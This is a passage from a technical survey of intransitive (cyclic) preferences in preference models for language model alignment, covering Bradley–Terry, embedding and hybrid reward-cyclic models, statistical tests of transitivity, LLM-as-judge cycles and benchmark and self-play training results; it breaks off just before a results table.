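These scores are averages of log-odds and differ from the scores that Bradley–Terry fits. In the running example, both methods rank the options C, B, A, but Bradley–Terry's scores are closer together, at 0.28, 0.14 and −0.41. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that when preferences are intransitive, a Bradley–Terry fit to win–loss data is not guaranteed to recover the ranking part of the log-odds, even if every pair is compared equally often.

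The remainder's share can be large even when the equilibrium is a single option, so it is not a reliable measure of how much the cycles matter. With D included, the remainder accounts for 71% of the squared total, although D wins every comparison. In the 51–49 example, the remainder's share is 33% even though there is no cycle, and B has the highest score even though A is the Condorcet winner. The scores also depend on which options are present. Adding D lowers C's score from 0.45 to 0.24. A developer has to add the two parts back together to find the equilibrium.

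The balance between the parts does determine the result. Suppose we keep the running example's scores fixed and gradually reduce the remainder from 1.15.

| Remainder per pair | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Above 0.74 | A mixture of A, B and C |
| Between 0.30 and 0.74 | B every time |
| Below 0.30 | C every time |

A model that stores both parts but underestimates the cyclic one by 40% would therefore remove the cycle, just as a single-score model does.

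### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates the ranking from the cycles in a preference model for language model responses. The paper illustrates the idea with the board game Stratego, where a model has to include both the ranks and the exceptions to them. Rank decides most contests, so a marshal beats a miner, but a miner can defuse a mine and a mine destroys a marshal.

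The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each response a score and a preference embedding, and predicts the log-odds

s(i ≻ j) = r(i) − r(j) + e(i, j),

where e(i, j) is the General Preference Model's score for the pair. A single language model computes both parts. With k planes it outputs 2k + 1 numbers for each response. The implementation limits r to a fixed range and otherwise follows the General Preference Model, with embeddings of length one and plane weights that depend on the prompt.

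The extra score removes the triangle limit for the running example. Subtracting the effect of the scores −0.60, 0.15 and 0.45 leaves a balanced cycle. Three unit vectors 120° apart, with a plane weight of 1.33, represent that cycle exactly. If vectors can have any length, the hybrid model can also represent D's wins exactly, using a score instead of the second plane above. If vectors must have length one, D's vector cannot be at the origin, but a high enough score still makes D beat the other three.

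The paper's case against using an embedding alone rests on its Theorem 4.7, which has two parts. The first is that an embedding can represent a cycle together with a dominant response that beats every member of it if and only if the embedding has more than one plane. For three-option cycles, this matches the earlier result of Rajkumar and colleagues. The second is that, for any number of planes, there is some cycle that the embedding cannot represent together with a dominant response.

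The proof of part two establishes less than this. It places the members of a large cycle around a circle and copies the same coordinates into every plane. No vector for a new response can then beat all of them, because its scores against them follow a sine wave, which is negative for half the circle. But this depends on how the proof embeds the cycle. The same cycle fits in one plane, which leaves a second plane for the dominant response, and the paper's proof of part one uses this construction. Rajkumar and colleagues' result that some tournaments need about √n coordinates is better evidence that embeddings of a fixed size cannot represent every tournament once n is large enough.

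The hybrid model is a restricted embedding. One plane can hold a Bradley–Terry score, so an ordinary embedding with one more plane can represent any pattern the hybrid can. The hybrid saves one number per response and may be easier to train, because it doesn't have to learn a ranking by rotating vectors. The implementation limits scores to a fixed range, so a high score is guaranteed to override any cycle only if that range is wide enough compared with the weights of the planes.

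To test whether training is easier, the researchers built three-response cycles from UltraFeedback in the same way as the CyclicPreference datasets. They added a fourth response that beat the others on all three criteria used in the cycle. Each prompt therefore had six preferences, three within the cycle and three favoring the fourth response over the others.

When both kinds of model were trained with identical settings, they learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to about 75% as the models identified the dominant response. A model would score 75% if it got the three pairs that include that response right and guessed the rest. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid models, with one or two planes plus a score, finished the first stage faster than a two-plane embedding and reached a higher final accuracy. A one-plane embedding failed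 to learn the cycle.

The theory predicts the embedding's failure with one plane. The result with two planes is more informative, because two planes can represent the pattern, so the embedding's lower accuracy must come from training. The one-plane hybrid did better with three numbers per response than the embedding did with four, which is reasonable evidence that a separate score helps when the data contain a clear winner above a cycle. But the researchers selected every prompt to have that pattern, so the test cannot show how often the advantage would matter on ordinary preference data.

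### How clean the separation is

The hybrid model's score holds the whole ranking only if the embeddings average to zero, so that the cyclic part gives no response an advantage over the others on average. The model's formula doesn't ensure this. The researchers found an average embedding of about (0.13, −0.51) in a one-plane hybrid trained on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs, with Gemma-2B-it as the base model. They acknowledge that the embedding may therefore capture some of the ranking.

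Unit vectors spread evenly around the circle would average to zero, and unit vectors all pointing the same way would have an average of length one. The measured average has length 0.53, so the deviation is large. Depending on a response's direction, the part of the model that is supposed to be purely cyclic could raise or lower its average log-odds by up to 0.53 times the plane's weight. Even an average of zero over the whole dataset would not ensure that this part is purely cyclic, because the decomposition applies separately to the responses for each prompt.

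This doesn't affect the equilibrium, which depends only on the sum of the two parts. A developer who wants a clean separation can restore it after training without changing the predicted probabilities. For a given set of responses, the developer calculates each response's average cyclic score, adds it to r, and subtracts the corresponding differences from the cyclic part.

The separation matters more when a training method treats the two parts differently. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also introduces Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, which emphasises the ranking early in training and brings in the cycles gradually. In round t, it multiplies the score difference by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t, where λ is a constant, usually 1. The aim is for a model to learn what makes responses generally good before it learns the finer trade-offs. The average policy provably approaches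 the equilibrium of the full game as the number of rounds grows.

Their experiments used three rounds. With λ = 1, the multiplier on the cyclic part is 0 in the first round and still only 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the scores. If we apply this schedule to the running example, C is the Condorcet winner in rounds one and two, B narrowly replaces it in round three, and the cycle first appears in round 22. So even a model that stores the running example perfectly would give the policy a game with a single best response in all three rounds.

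### A Bayesian version

Okahara and colleagues use the same decomposition to measure how certain a cycle is, given the data. Their Bayesian intransitive Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score and adds a cyclic part to the log-odds. An extended version also includes known attributes of each pair. The model produces a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of log-odds is given the data, rather than a single best fit.

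The cyclic part has many more free parameters than the ranking. With n options, there are n − 1 independent score differences and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent cyclic components, so ten options have 9 score differences and 36 cyclic components. To avoid finding cycles in noise, Okahara and colleagues use a horseshoe prior, which pulls most cyclic components towards zero but lets a few stay large if the data strongly support them. The model therefore behaves much like Bradley–Terry when the evidence for cycles is weak.

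The model also gives the probability that a cycle exists. For each sample from the posterior, it adds the log-odds around every three options. If A beats B and B beats C, the three options form a cycle exactly when this sum is greater than the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the running example, the sum is 3.45 and the threshold is 1.25. The share of samples with no cycle is the posterior probability that a ranking agrees with all majority preferences. A developer could also compute a maximal lottery for each sample to see how much the equilibrium depends on uncertain comparisons.

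In simulations with ten options and 20 comparisons per pair, the new model's 95% intervals for the log-odds contained the true value 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bayesian version of ordinary Bradley–Terry. For the ranking part alone, the Bradley–Terry intervals contained the true value 92% of the time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry was therefore reliable for the general ranking but not for individual pairs, which determine the equilibrium. The simulations favour the new model because Okahara and colleagues generated the data from its extended version, with substantial cycles built in.

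They also applied the extended model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. Every posterior sample contained a cycle, and the cyclic part accounted for 43% of the squared log-odds. Males generally dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. Sex and mating together explained 82% of the ranking part and 34% of the cyclic part. The original observer had noted that dominance between males and females could reverse during the breeding season, and Okahara and colleagues warn that combining fights from different times may have affected both parts. For nine guanacos with only 503 recorded interactions, the base model gave a 63% probability that a ranking agreed with every majority, which left it uncertain whether there was a cycle.

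This approach suits a fixed list of options better than an open-ended set of responses. The model has no evidence about the cyclic part of a pair that nobody has compared, so its estimate for that pair relies on its assumptions and any known attributes. The computation also grows quickly, because a thousand options would have almost 500,000 cyclic components. For newly written responses, a developer would still need a network that computes scores and vectors from text, as the hybrid model does. That network gives a single estimate of each cycle and no measure of whether the cycle is real.

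## Whether the cycles are real or sampling noise

Chance alone can produce a cycle. Suppose annotators are indifferent among three options, so that each option in a pair is equally likely to win the majority, independently of the other pairs. The three majorities can come out in eight equally likely ways, and two of those form a cycle, one in each direction. A developer who estimates each pair separately would find a cycle a quarter of the time. With ten tied options, the chance that one of them beats all nine others is 10 × (1/2)⁹, or about 2%. The other 98% of the time, the estimated game has no Condorcet winner and its maximal lottery is a mixture.

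Real differences between the options reduce this risk but do not remove it. Let A beat B 55% of the time, B beat C 55%, and A beat C 60%. Bradley–Terry describes these preferences almost exactly, because the first two log-odds add up to the third, and A is the Condorcet winner. With 25 comparisons per pair, the sample majority points the wrong way 30.6% of the time for a 55% preference and 15.4% of the time for the 60% preference. A false cycle can arise in two ways:

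- Only the result for A and C is wrong: 0.694 × 0.694 × 0.154 = 7.4%.
- Both 55% preferences come out wrong and the 60% preference comes out right: 0.306 × 0.306 × 0.846 = 7.9%.

The total is 15.3%. It falls to about 4% with 101 comparisons per pair and to about 0.05% with 401.

A free pairwise estimate turns a false cycle into a false mixture. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, but in a sample of 25 comparisons per pair, A beats B 14 times, B beats C 14 times, and C beats A 13 times. The maximal lottery for these results gives A and C 3/7 each and B 1/7, although C is truly the worst option. Bradley–Terry, fitted to the same 75 comparisons, ranks A first because A won 26 of them, B 25 and C 24. Over many such samples, Bradley–Terry puts A first about 69% of the time (by a normal approximation that splits ties). The free estimate gives A all the probability in 59% of samples, mixes the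 three options in 15%, and gives all the probability to B or C in the remaining 26%. Assuming a ranking therefore helps when a ranking is true, though only modestly here.

False mixtures also do little harm, because they arise mainly when the options are close. Always choosing A would beat the mixture above only 55% of the time. When the options are exactly tied, every lottery is maximal, so the mistake does no harm.

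Noise can also hide a real cycle. With 25 comparisons per pair, the cycle in the running example appears in 83% of samples. When it doesn't, it is usually because B won most of the sampled comparisons with A, even though the true preference is 60% for A.

### Prediction with few and many comparisons

If cycles are strong compared with the noise, a model that can represent them should predict new comparisons better than a transitive model. Tang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven from games and sports and one of Chatbot Arena votes on language models. Each method predicted every result from the earlier ones, then updated its estimates.

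Elo and its relatives Glicko and TrueSkill give each player a single score, and Glicko and TrueSkill also track how uncertain that score is. A fourth method, Elo2k, gives each player two vectors of four numbers and compares players by the same rule as a preference embedding with four equally weighted planes. The fifth uses the win rate of each pair, pulled towards 50% by adding ten imaginary games. The table gives the average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693.

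| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Best single-score method | Embedding | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju (a board game) | 5,000 | 50 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
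| Hearthstone (card decks) | 27 | 4,626 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

A single score predicted best on all six sparse datasets. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total loss into misspecification error, which is the loss the model would have had with the best fixed parameters in hindsight, and regret, which is the extra loss from learning those parameters game by game. For N players and T games, Elo's average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T), even when no Bradley–Terry model describes the data. Elo2k has no such guarantee because its loss is not convex. It usually has lower misspecification error than Elo but needs many more games to benefit.

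Elo2k predicted better than Elo once Tang and colleagues cut the Go data down to 480 players who had each played thousands of games. Elo2k's regret typically outweighed its advantage when the dataset had fewer than about a thousand games per player.

These results measure how well the models predict, not whether cycles exist. In simulations with dense data, the richer models could predict better than Elo even though every simulated table of probabilities was transitive, because they could fit win rates that did not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Tang and colleagues also tested that formula directly by fitting scores to half of each dataset and checking whether those scores improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the model were correct, any improvement would be due to chance. The scores were not enough to reject the model on the two densest datasets, so for those they used predictors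 from a small embedding instead. They rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight datasets, but changes in players' skill could also cause a rejection without any cycles. They add that transitivity itself is difficult to test when most pairs of players have never met.

Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to alignment, is the exception to the pattern. It is the densest of the eight, yet the embedding predicted no better than a single score, and even in hindsight the best fits of the two were almost equally good. This is evidence against strong cycles in people's votes between whole language models. It is weaker evidence against cycles among responses to one prompt, because the votes pool many prompts, and cycles that run in different directions on different prompts could cancel out.

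Alignment data are usually much sparser, with each response appearing in only a few comparisons, which favours a simple model. But a neural network that takes the text as input can also learn from comparisons of similar responses, so the threshold of a thousand games does not apply directly.

### Violations, cycles and top cycles

Three different findings are often called intransitivity: a violation of strong stochastic transitivity, a cycle, and a top cycle of three or more options. They affect the equilibrium differently.

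Every cycle violates strong stochastic transitivity, but not every violation involves a cycle, as the 51–49 example showed. Unequal noise can also produce a violation without a cycle. Suppose A's average quality is 2, B's is 1 and C's is 0, but judgements of A vary widely (a standard deviation of 3) while judgements of the others barely vary (0.1). With normally distributed judgements, A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C almost always, and A beats C 75% of the time. The majorities follow the order of average quality, so there is no cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity is violated because it requires A to beat C at least as often as B does.

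A cycle may also be below an option that beats every other, such as option D, which then takes all the probability. When no pair is tied, the true maximal lottery is a mixture only if there is a cycle at the top, so evidence of either weaker finding does not show whether a single-score model has changed the equilibrium.

### A test on seven language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Their subjects were seven language models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, all available for download, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The models made choices in four tasks with 50 items each:

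- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, with characters from the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars
- which of two American cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and the options in both orders. Each option had a random letter as its label, so a bias towards "A" or "B" could not favour a particular item.

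The test works as follows.

1. It orders the 50 items by Borda score.
2. For every three items i, j and k in that order, it calculates the shortfall max(max(p(i, j), p(j, k)) − p(i, k), 0), where p(i, j) is the observed rate at which i beats j.
3. It averages the shortfall over all 19,600 triples.
4. For comparison, it fits a null model in which the probability that i beats j depends only on the gap between their Borda scores. The probability must be one half when the gap is zero and must not fall as the gap grows, but the curve can otherwise take any shape.
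5. It simulates 1,000 datasets from the null model with the same number of comparisons per pair. The p-value is the share of simulations whose average shortfall is at least as large as the observed one.

Step 5 accounts for sampling noise, because data simulated from a single ordering also show shortfalls by chance. The null model adapts work by Rahul Singh and Ori Davidov on cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons. Chawla and colleagues intend it to represent any model, such as Bradley–Terry or Thurstone's, in which each item has one score and each judgement adds independent noise from the same distribution.

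The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the null model's in nearly all combinations of model and task. Pooling different wordings and orders could create such a result artificially, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, each with its own Borda order and null model. All of these tests were significant at the 5% level, and most reached the lowest p-value possible with 1,000 simulations.

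The median excess over the null model ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. All seven models had a larger excess on the moral dilemmas than on the jokes. The models also violated the condition on both factual tasks, where a correct order exists, so a violation can come from patchy knowledge rather than a conflict of values.

This is good evidence against the simplest noise explanation, but it does not show that top cycles exist. Preferences like those in the 51–49 example and unequal noise both produce violations without a cycle. The null model excludes both, so it covers only some of the ways preferences can follow a single ordering. It also depends on an approximation, because a gap in scores does not correspond exactly to a gap in Borda scores.

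The statistic can even miss a strong cycle. In the running example alone, the Borda order is C, B, A. C beats A 90% of the time, which exceeds both C's 30% against B and B's 40% against A, so the formula gives a shortfall of zero. The test therefore measures departures from the Borda order, and neither a high nor a low result can be read as a count of cycles.

Chawla and colleagues report some individual cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The task has 47 other characters, so this cycle may or may not be at the top of the model's preferences.

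### Cycles among language model judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare other models' answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counted how often such a judge's preferences among three answers to the same instruction were non-transitive. With only three answers, any cycle is a top cycle, so this study comes closest to measuring the cycles that change the equilibrium. However, its judges were two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, not people.

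The answers were models' responses to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. Xu and colleagues showed each pair of answers to the judge in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities it gave each answer. They did this for four sets of three models, some closely matched and others far apart.

The headline rates of non-transitive preferences are high, at 4% to 8% of instructions for GPT-4-Turbo, depending on the set of models, and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But these figures treat any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they count some patterns of ties as non-transitive, such as when A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A Bradley–Terry judge can produce this pattern. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, which counts as two ties and a win.

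Without the tie rule, the rates were between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Deciding each comparison by a fair coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The low rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, does not mean that it judged well. The order of the answers affected its preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that, once averaging removed this effect, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, put the answers in a consistent order.

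Sensitivity to the order of the answers accounts for most of the remaining cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate was on three closely matched models, where its preferences formed a cycle on 23 instructions. On 22 of these, at least one preference changed when the answers were swapped. There was only one cycle among the 217 instructions where all three preferences stayed the same. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its preferences more consistent across orders but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues conclude that order effects are not the only cause and that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. The single cycle is little evidence for this, although the increase in cycles with reasoning is consistent with it.

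Noise can create a cycle even when preferences are averaged over all instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycle in these averages among 20 models, which form 1,140 groups of three. When they used one randomly chosen judgement per pair and instruction instead of all four, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat and Claude 3 Opus.

They describe the remaining inconsistencies between whole models as "soft non-transitivity", but their main example does not violate even strong stochastic transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and it actually did so 72% of the time. This difference departs from the Bradley–Terry formula but does not change which model wins. To make rankings more stable, they compared every pair of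 models and fit Bradley–Terry to the results. The resulting ranking had a 96.4% correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, up from 95.0% for AlpacaEval's usual method of comparing each model with one fixed model.

### When theory predicts cycles

Liu and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from a mathematical model of annotators. They assume that each of m annotators has a strict ranking of n responses. In the simplest version, known as impartial culture, each annotator's ranking is an independent draw in which all n! possible rankings are equally likely. They prove that with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is at least

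1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

A cycle is unlikely when there are few responses. Three annotators who rank three responses form a cycle only if they hold the three rotations of the same circular order, as Ana, Bob and Carla do. There are two circular orders and six ways to assign the rotations of each to the annotators, so 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues also simulated populations by drawing the shares of the six rankings at random, and about 6% of those populations had a cycle.

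The theorem extends to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λ(i). An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. As long as all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, the probability of a cycle still approaches one, though the constants now depend on the number of annotators.

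These results concern any cycle. A separate theorem covers the condition that makes the equilibrium a mixture, the absence of a Condorcet winner. Under the same assumptions, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability. With a large fixed number of annotators it is close to 1/n.

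Whether these cycles are real depends on whether the developer wants the policy to represent the sampled annotators or the population they come from. In the Luce model, the first time an annotator picks either i or j, the pick is i with probability λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), so this is also the probability that a randomly drawn annotator ranks i above j. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights. The population therefore has no cycle, and the response with the largest weight is its Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem appear only because a fixed number of annotators is a small sample compared with a growing number of responses. Under impartial culture, the population has no cycle either, because it is indifferent between every pair.

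If the m annotators are the whole group the developer wants to satisfy, their cycle is a fact about that group. If they stand in for a larger public, as they usually do in alignment, the cycle is sampling noise, and cycles would disappear with more annotators as long as the set of responses stayed fixed and their weights all differed. Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to abandon reward models, but if the annotators are a sample, it supports caution about unconstrained pairwise estimates.

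Cycles can exist in the population itself only if preferences depart from the Luce model, and the theorem does not show how common such preferences are. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data.

### Mixtures of consistent orderings

Chawla and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which a cycle may come from pooling answers that each follow one of several consistent orderings, rather than from noise or incoherent preferences. They suggest that a language model is like a group of people whose individual rankings are consistent but whose majority preferences form a cycle, because its training text comes from millions of authors and its later training uses feedback from many annotators.

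Their mixture Bradley–Terry model turns this idea into a formula. It contains several components, each with its own full set of scores. For each comparison, the model draws component k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) the component then tosses a fair coin, which represents cases where a language model in effect picks at random. Otherwise it follows Bradley–Terry. The pooled probability that i beats j is

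P(i ≻ j) = Σ π(k) · [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) · σ(r_k(i) − r_k(j))], summed over components k.

Each term in the sum follows a ranking, but the total may not, because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging scores. Two components are enough for a cycle. Suppose that two thirds of comparisons follow a component that ranks C above B and B above A, with odds of 2 to 1 for each adjacent pair. The other third follow a component with the opposite order and odds of 20 to 1 for each adjacent pair. With no coin tosses, the pooled probabilities are as follows.

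| Comparison | First component (weight 2/3) | Second component (weight 1/3) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 33.3% | 95.2% | 54.0% |
| B over C | 33.3% | 95.2% | 54.0% |
| C over A | 80.0% | 0.2% | 53.4% |

The smaller component decides the two close comparisons because it is much more consistent, while the larger one decides the comparison between C and A, where its preference is stronger. The maximal lottery for the pooled probabilities gives A and C about 35% each and B about 30%. If both components followed their rankings without error, the larger one would decide every majority and there would be no cycle.

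A mixture of Bradley–Terry models cannot produce every cycle. Random rankings can generate any Bradley–Terry component, so the limit on populations of consistent rankings also applies to the mixture. The running example exceeds that limit.

Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures with up to five components. They summarised each fit by its effective number of components, which is one when a single component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. On the Moral Machine, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They tested the mixtures' predictions by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture matched or beat single-component Bradley–Terry in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

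On the factual tasks, the extra components seem to reflect mistakes about particular items. Denver, for example, is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranked it 41st of the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third. Better knowledge would presumably remove this kind of disagreement, but disagreements about values could persist.

The evidence for the mixture explanation is weaker than the evidence for violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the earlier test found excess violations but the fit found only one component, so a mixture of orderings does not explain those violations. One of the eight, OLMo 3 7B on the half-lives, had among the largest excesses in the study. The prediction comparison also included no model that expresses cycles directly, such as a preference embedding, so it cannot distinguish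 a mixture of orderings from a cyclic preference. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns and that nothing outside the fits confirms the components. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but was less reliable with five, so counts close to five are doubtful.

The study represents people only through a mixture fitted to votes from the original Moral Machine survey. The main component, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women. It resembles Gemma 4 31B's single ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.68. A second component, with 26%, gives priority to doctors, executives and people who cross legally over children and pregnant women. A third has the remaining 15%.

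This is evidence that people disagree in a structured way, but not that their pooled preferences contain a top cycle. If the 59% component followed its ranking without error, that ranking would decide every pairwise majority, and its first choice would be the Condorcet winner. Noise within the components could still allow a cycle, as in the two-component example. Chawla and colleagues report their transitivity test only for the language models, so it doesn't rule out a cycle in the human votes.

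## Whether the choice of preference model changes the aligned system

The frequency of strong cycles does not show whether a preference model that can express them will lead to a better language model. Researchers have tested this by changing the preference model and keeping the rest of the training as similar as they can. They then measured how often the preference model picked the better response, or how well a policy trained on it performed.

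### Accuracy on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models and their own General Preference Models from two language models, Gemma-2B-it and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the Skywork collection, about 80,000 preference pairs from various domains. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, which measures how often a preference model, given two responses to a prompt, favours the one marked as better. Its four sections cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning.

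With the small base model, average accuracy rose from 74.85% for Bradley–Terry to 82.29% for the best General Preference Model. With the large one, it rose from 90.56% to 91.90%. Most of the small model's gain came from the two chat sections, which each improved by about 12 points, while Bradley–Terry stayed slightly ahead on safety.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later compared both kinds of model, retrained from scratch on a version of the same collection, with its own hybrid, which gives each response a score as well as an embedding. The table shows the average accuracies.

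| Preference model | 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 2B, rerun | 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 8B, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| Embedding, one plane | 80.33 | 80.99 | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| Embedding, two planes | 80.43 | 80.79 | 91.60 | 91.08 |
| Embedding, three planes | 82.29 | – | 91.86 | – |
| Embedding, four planes | 81.00 | – | 91.90 | – |
| Hybrid, one plane | – | 82.20 | – | 91.84 |
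| Hybrid, two planes | – | 81.78 | – | 91.99 |

The small embedding models scored about the same in both studies, but the small Bradley–Terry model scored 4.9 points higher in the rerun, so the one-plane embedding's lead fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. The Bradley–Terry model may have improved because the rerun divided every model's predicted log-odds by 0.1 in the training loss, while Zhang and colleagues list that setting only for their own model. Neither study tests this explanation. Whatever the cause, most of the original gain on the small model seems to reflect a weak baseline.

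A lead of about one point is no larger than the effect of minor design choices. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 versions of the 8B embedding model, with one to four planes, with and without the weights computed from the prompt, and with and without rescaling vectors to length one. The versions' average scores ranged from 90.18% to 91.90%, and three scored below Bradley–Terry.

### RewardBench 2

On RewardBench 2, a harder test with six sections, a preference model must pick the best of four responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports average scores of 70.10% for the 8B Bradley–Terry model, 70.08% for the better of two General Preference Models and 70.95% for the better of two hybrids. The corresponding 2B scores are 55.93%, 56.40% and 57.63%. The better hybrid scores highest at both sizes, but the General Preference Model, which uses the embedding alone, has no consistent advantage over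 Bradley–Terry's single score.

The paper emphasizes the Ties section, where several answers are equally valid and a model must separate them from the wrong ones. The 8B hybrid scored 74.51% there and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. All the reported Ties scores are multiples of 1/102, which is consistent with a section of 102 prompts, so the hybrid's lead would be a single prompt. Its overall lead is also fragile. Removing the rescaling of vectors to length one lowered the average by 0.97 points for the one-plane 8B hybrid but raised it by 0.58 for the two-plane version, to 71.25%, the highest average in the study.

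Neither benchmark tests whether a model can represent a cycle. On RewardBench, a single-score model gets a pair right by giving the better response the higher number. When a question has one best response out of four, that response is a Condorcet winner by construction, and a single score can represent it perfectly. A more flexible model may still do better because its extra outputs make training easier or because cycles in the training data distort Bradley–Terry's scores for other pairs, but the accuracy gain does not show which of these happened. The CyclicPreference test and the synthetic test with a dominant response do measure cycles, but only on prompts that researchers selected because they contained one.

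### Policies trained by self-play

Zhang and colleagues also used their preference models to train a policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for three rounds with each of two methods. In each round of Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model estimates each one's average win rate against the group. Training then makes responses with high win rates more likely. General Preference Optimization does the same with log-odds instead of win probabilities.

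The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as both the judge and the fixed opponent. Language model judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. Before training, the policy scored about 23% on both. The next table gives the results after three rounds of training, with the Bradley–Terry figure before each arrow and the General Preference Model figure after it.

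| Training method and size of preference model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12 → 45.61 | 40.01 → 36.06 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92 → 41.64 | 42.55 → 39.45 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| General Preference Optimization, 2B | 44.20 → 48.25 | 42.21 → 37.74 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| General Preference Optimization, 8B | 38.56 → 41.54 | 40.37 → 38.98 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

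The General Preference Model gave a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate in every row, so which preference model looks better depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may favour answers that address several aspects of a prompt. A simpler explanation is that the policies learned to write longer answers and the judge rewarded them for length.

Two of their other results support the simpler explanation. The policy in the last row wrote answers 65% longer than those of its Bradley–Terry counterpart, but scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, compared with 8.26 for the Bradley–Terry policy and 8.03 for the untrained policy. Zhang and colleagues also ran one round of a version that corrects the training update for length, using the 2B preference models and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The length-controlled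 win rates were 45.55% for the General Preference Model and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

### The hybrid model's policies

The policy experiments in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also run for three rounds, with five responses per prompt. They compare Bradley–Terry, a two-plane General Preference Model and a two-plane hybrid under SPPO. A fourth policy uses the hybrid with the paper's dynamic schedule, which emphasises the ranking in early rounds and adds the cyclic part later. GPT-4o-mini judged the AlpacaEval answers. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers to Arena-Hard-v0.1, a set of difficult prompts, to measure the win rate against an older GPT-4.

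Each cell below gives the third-round result with the 2B preference model, then with the 8B one.

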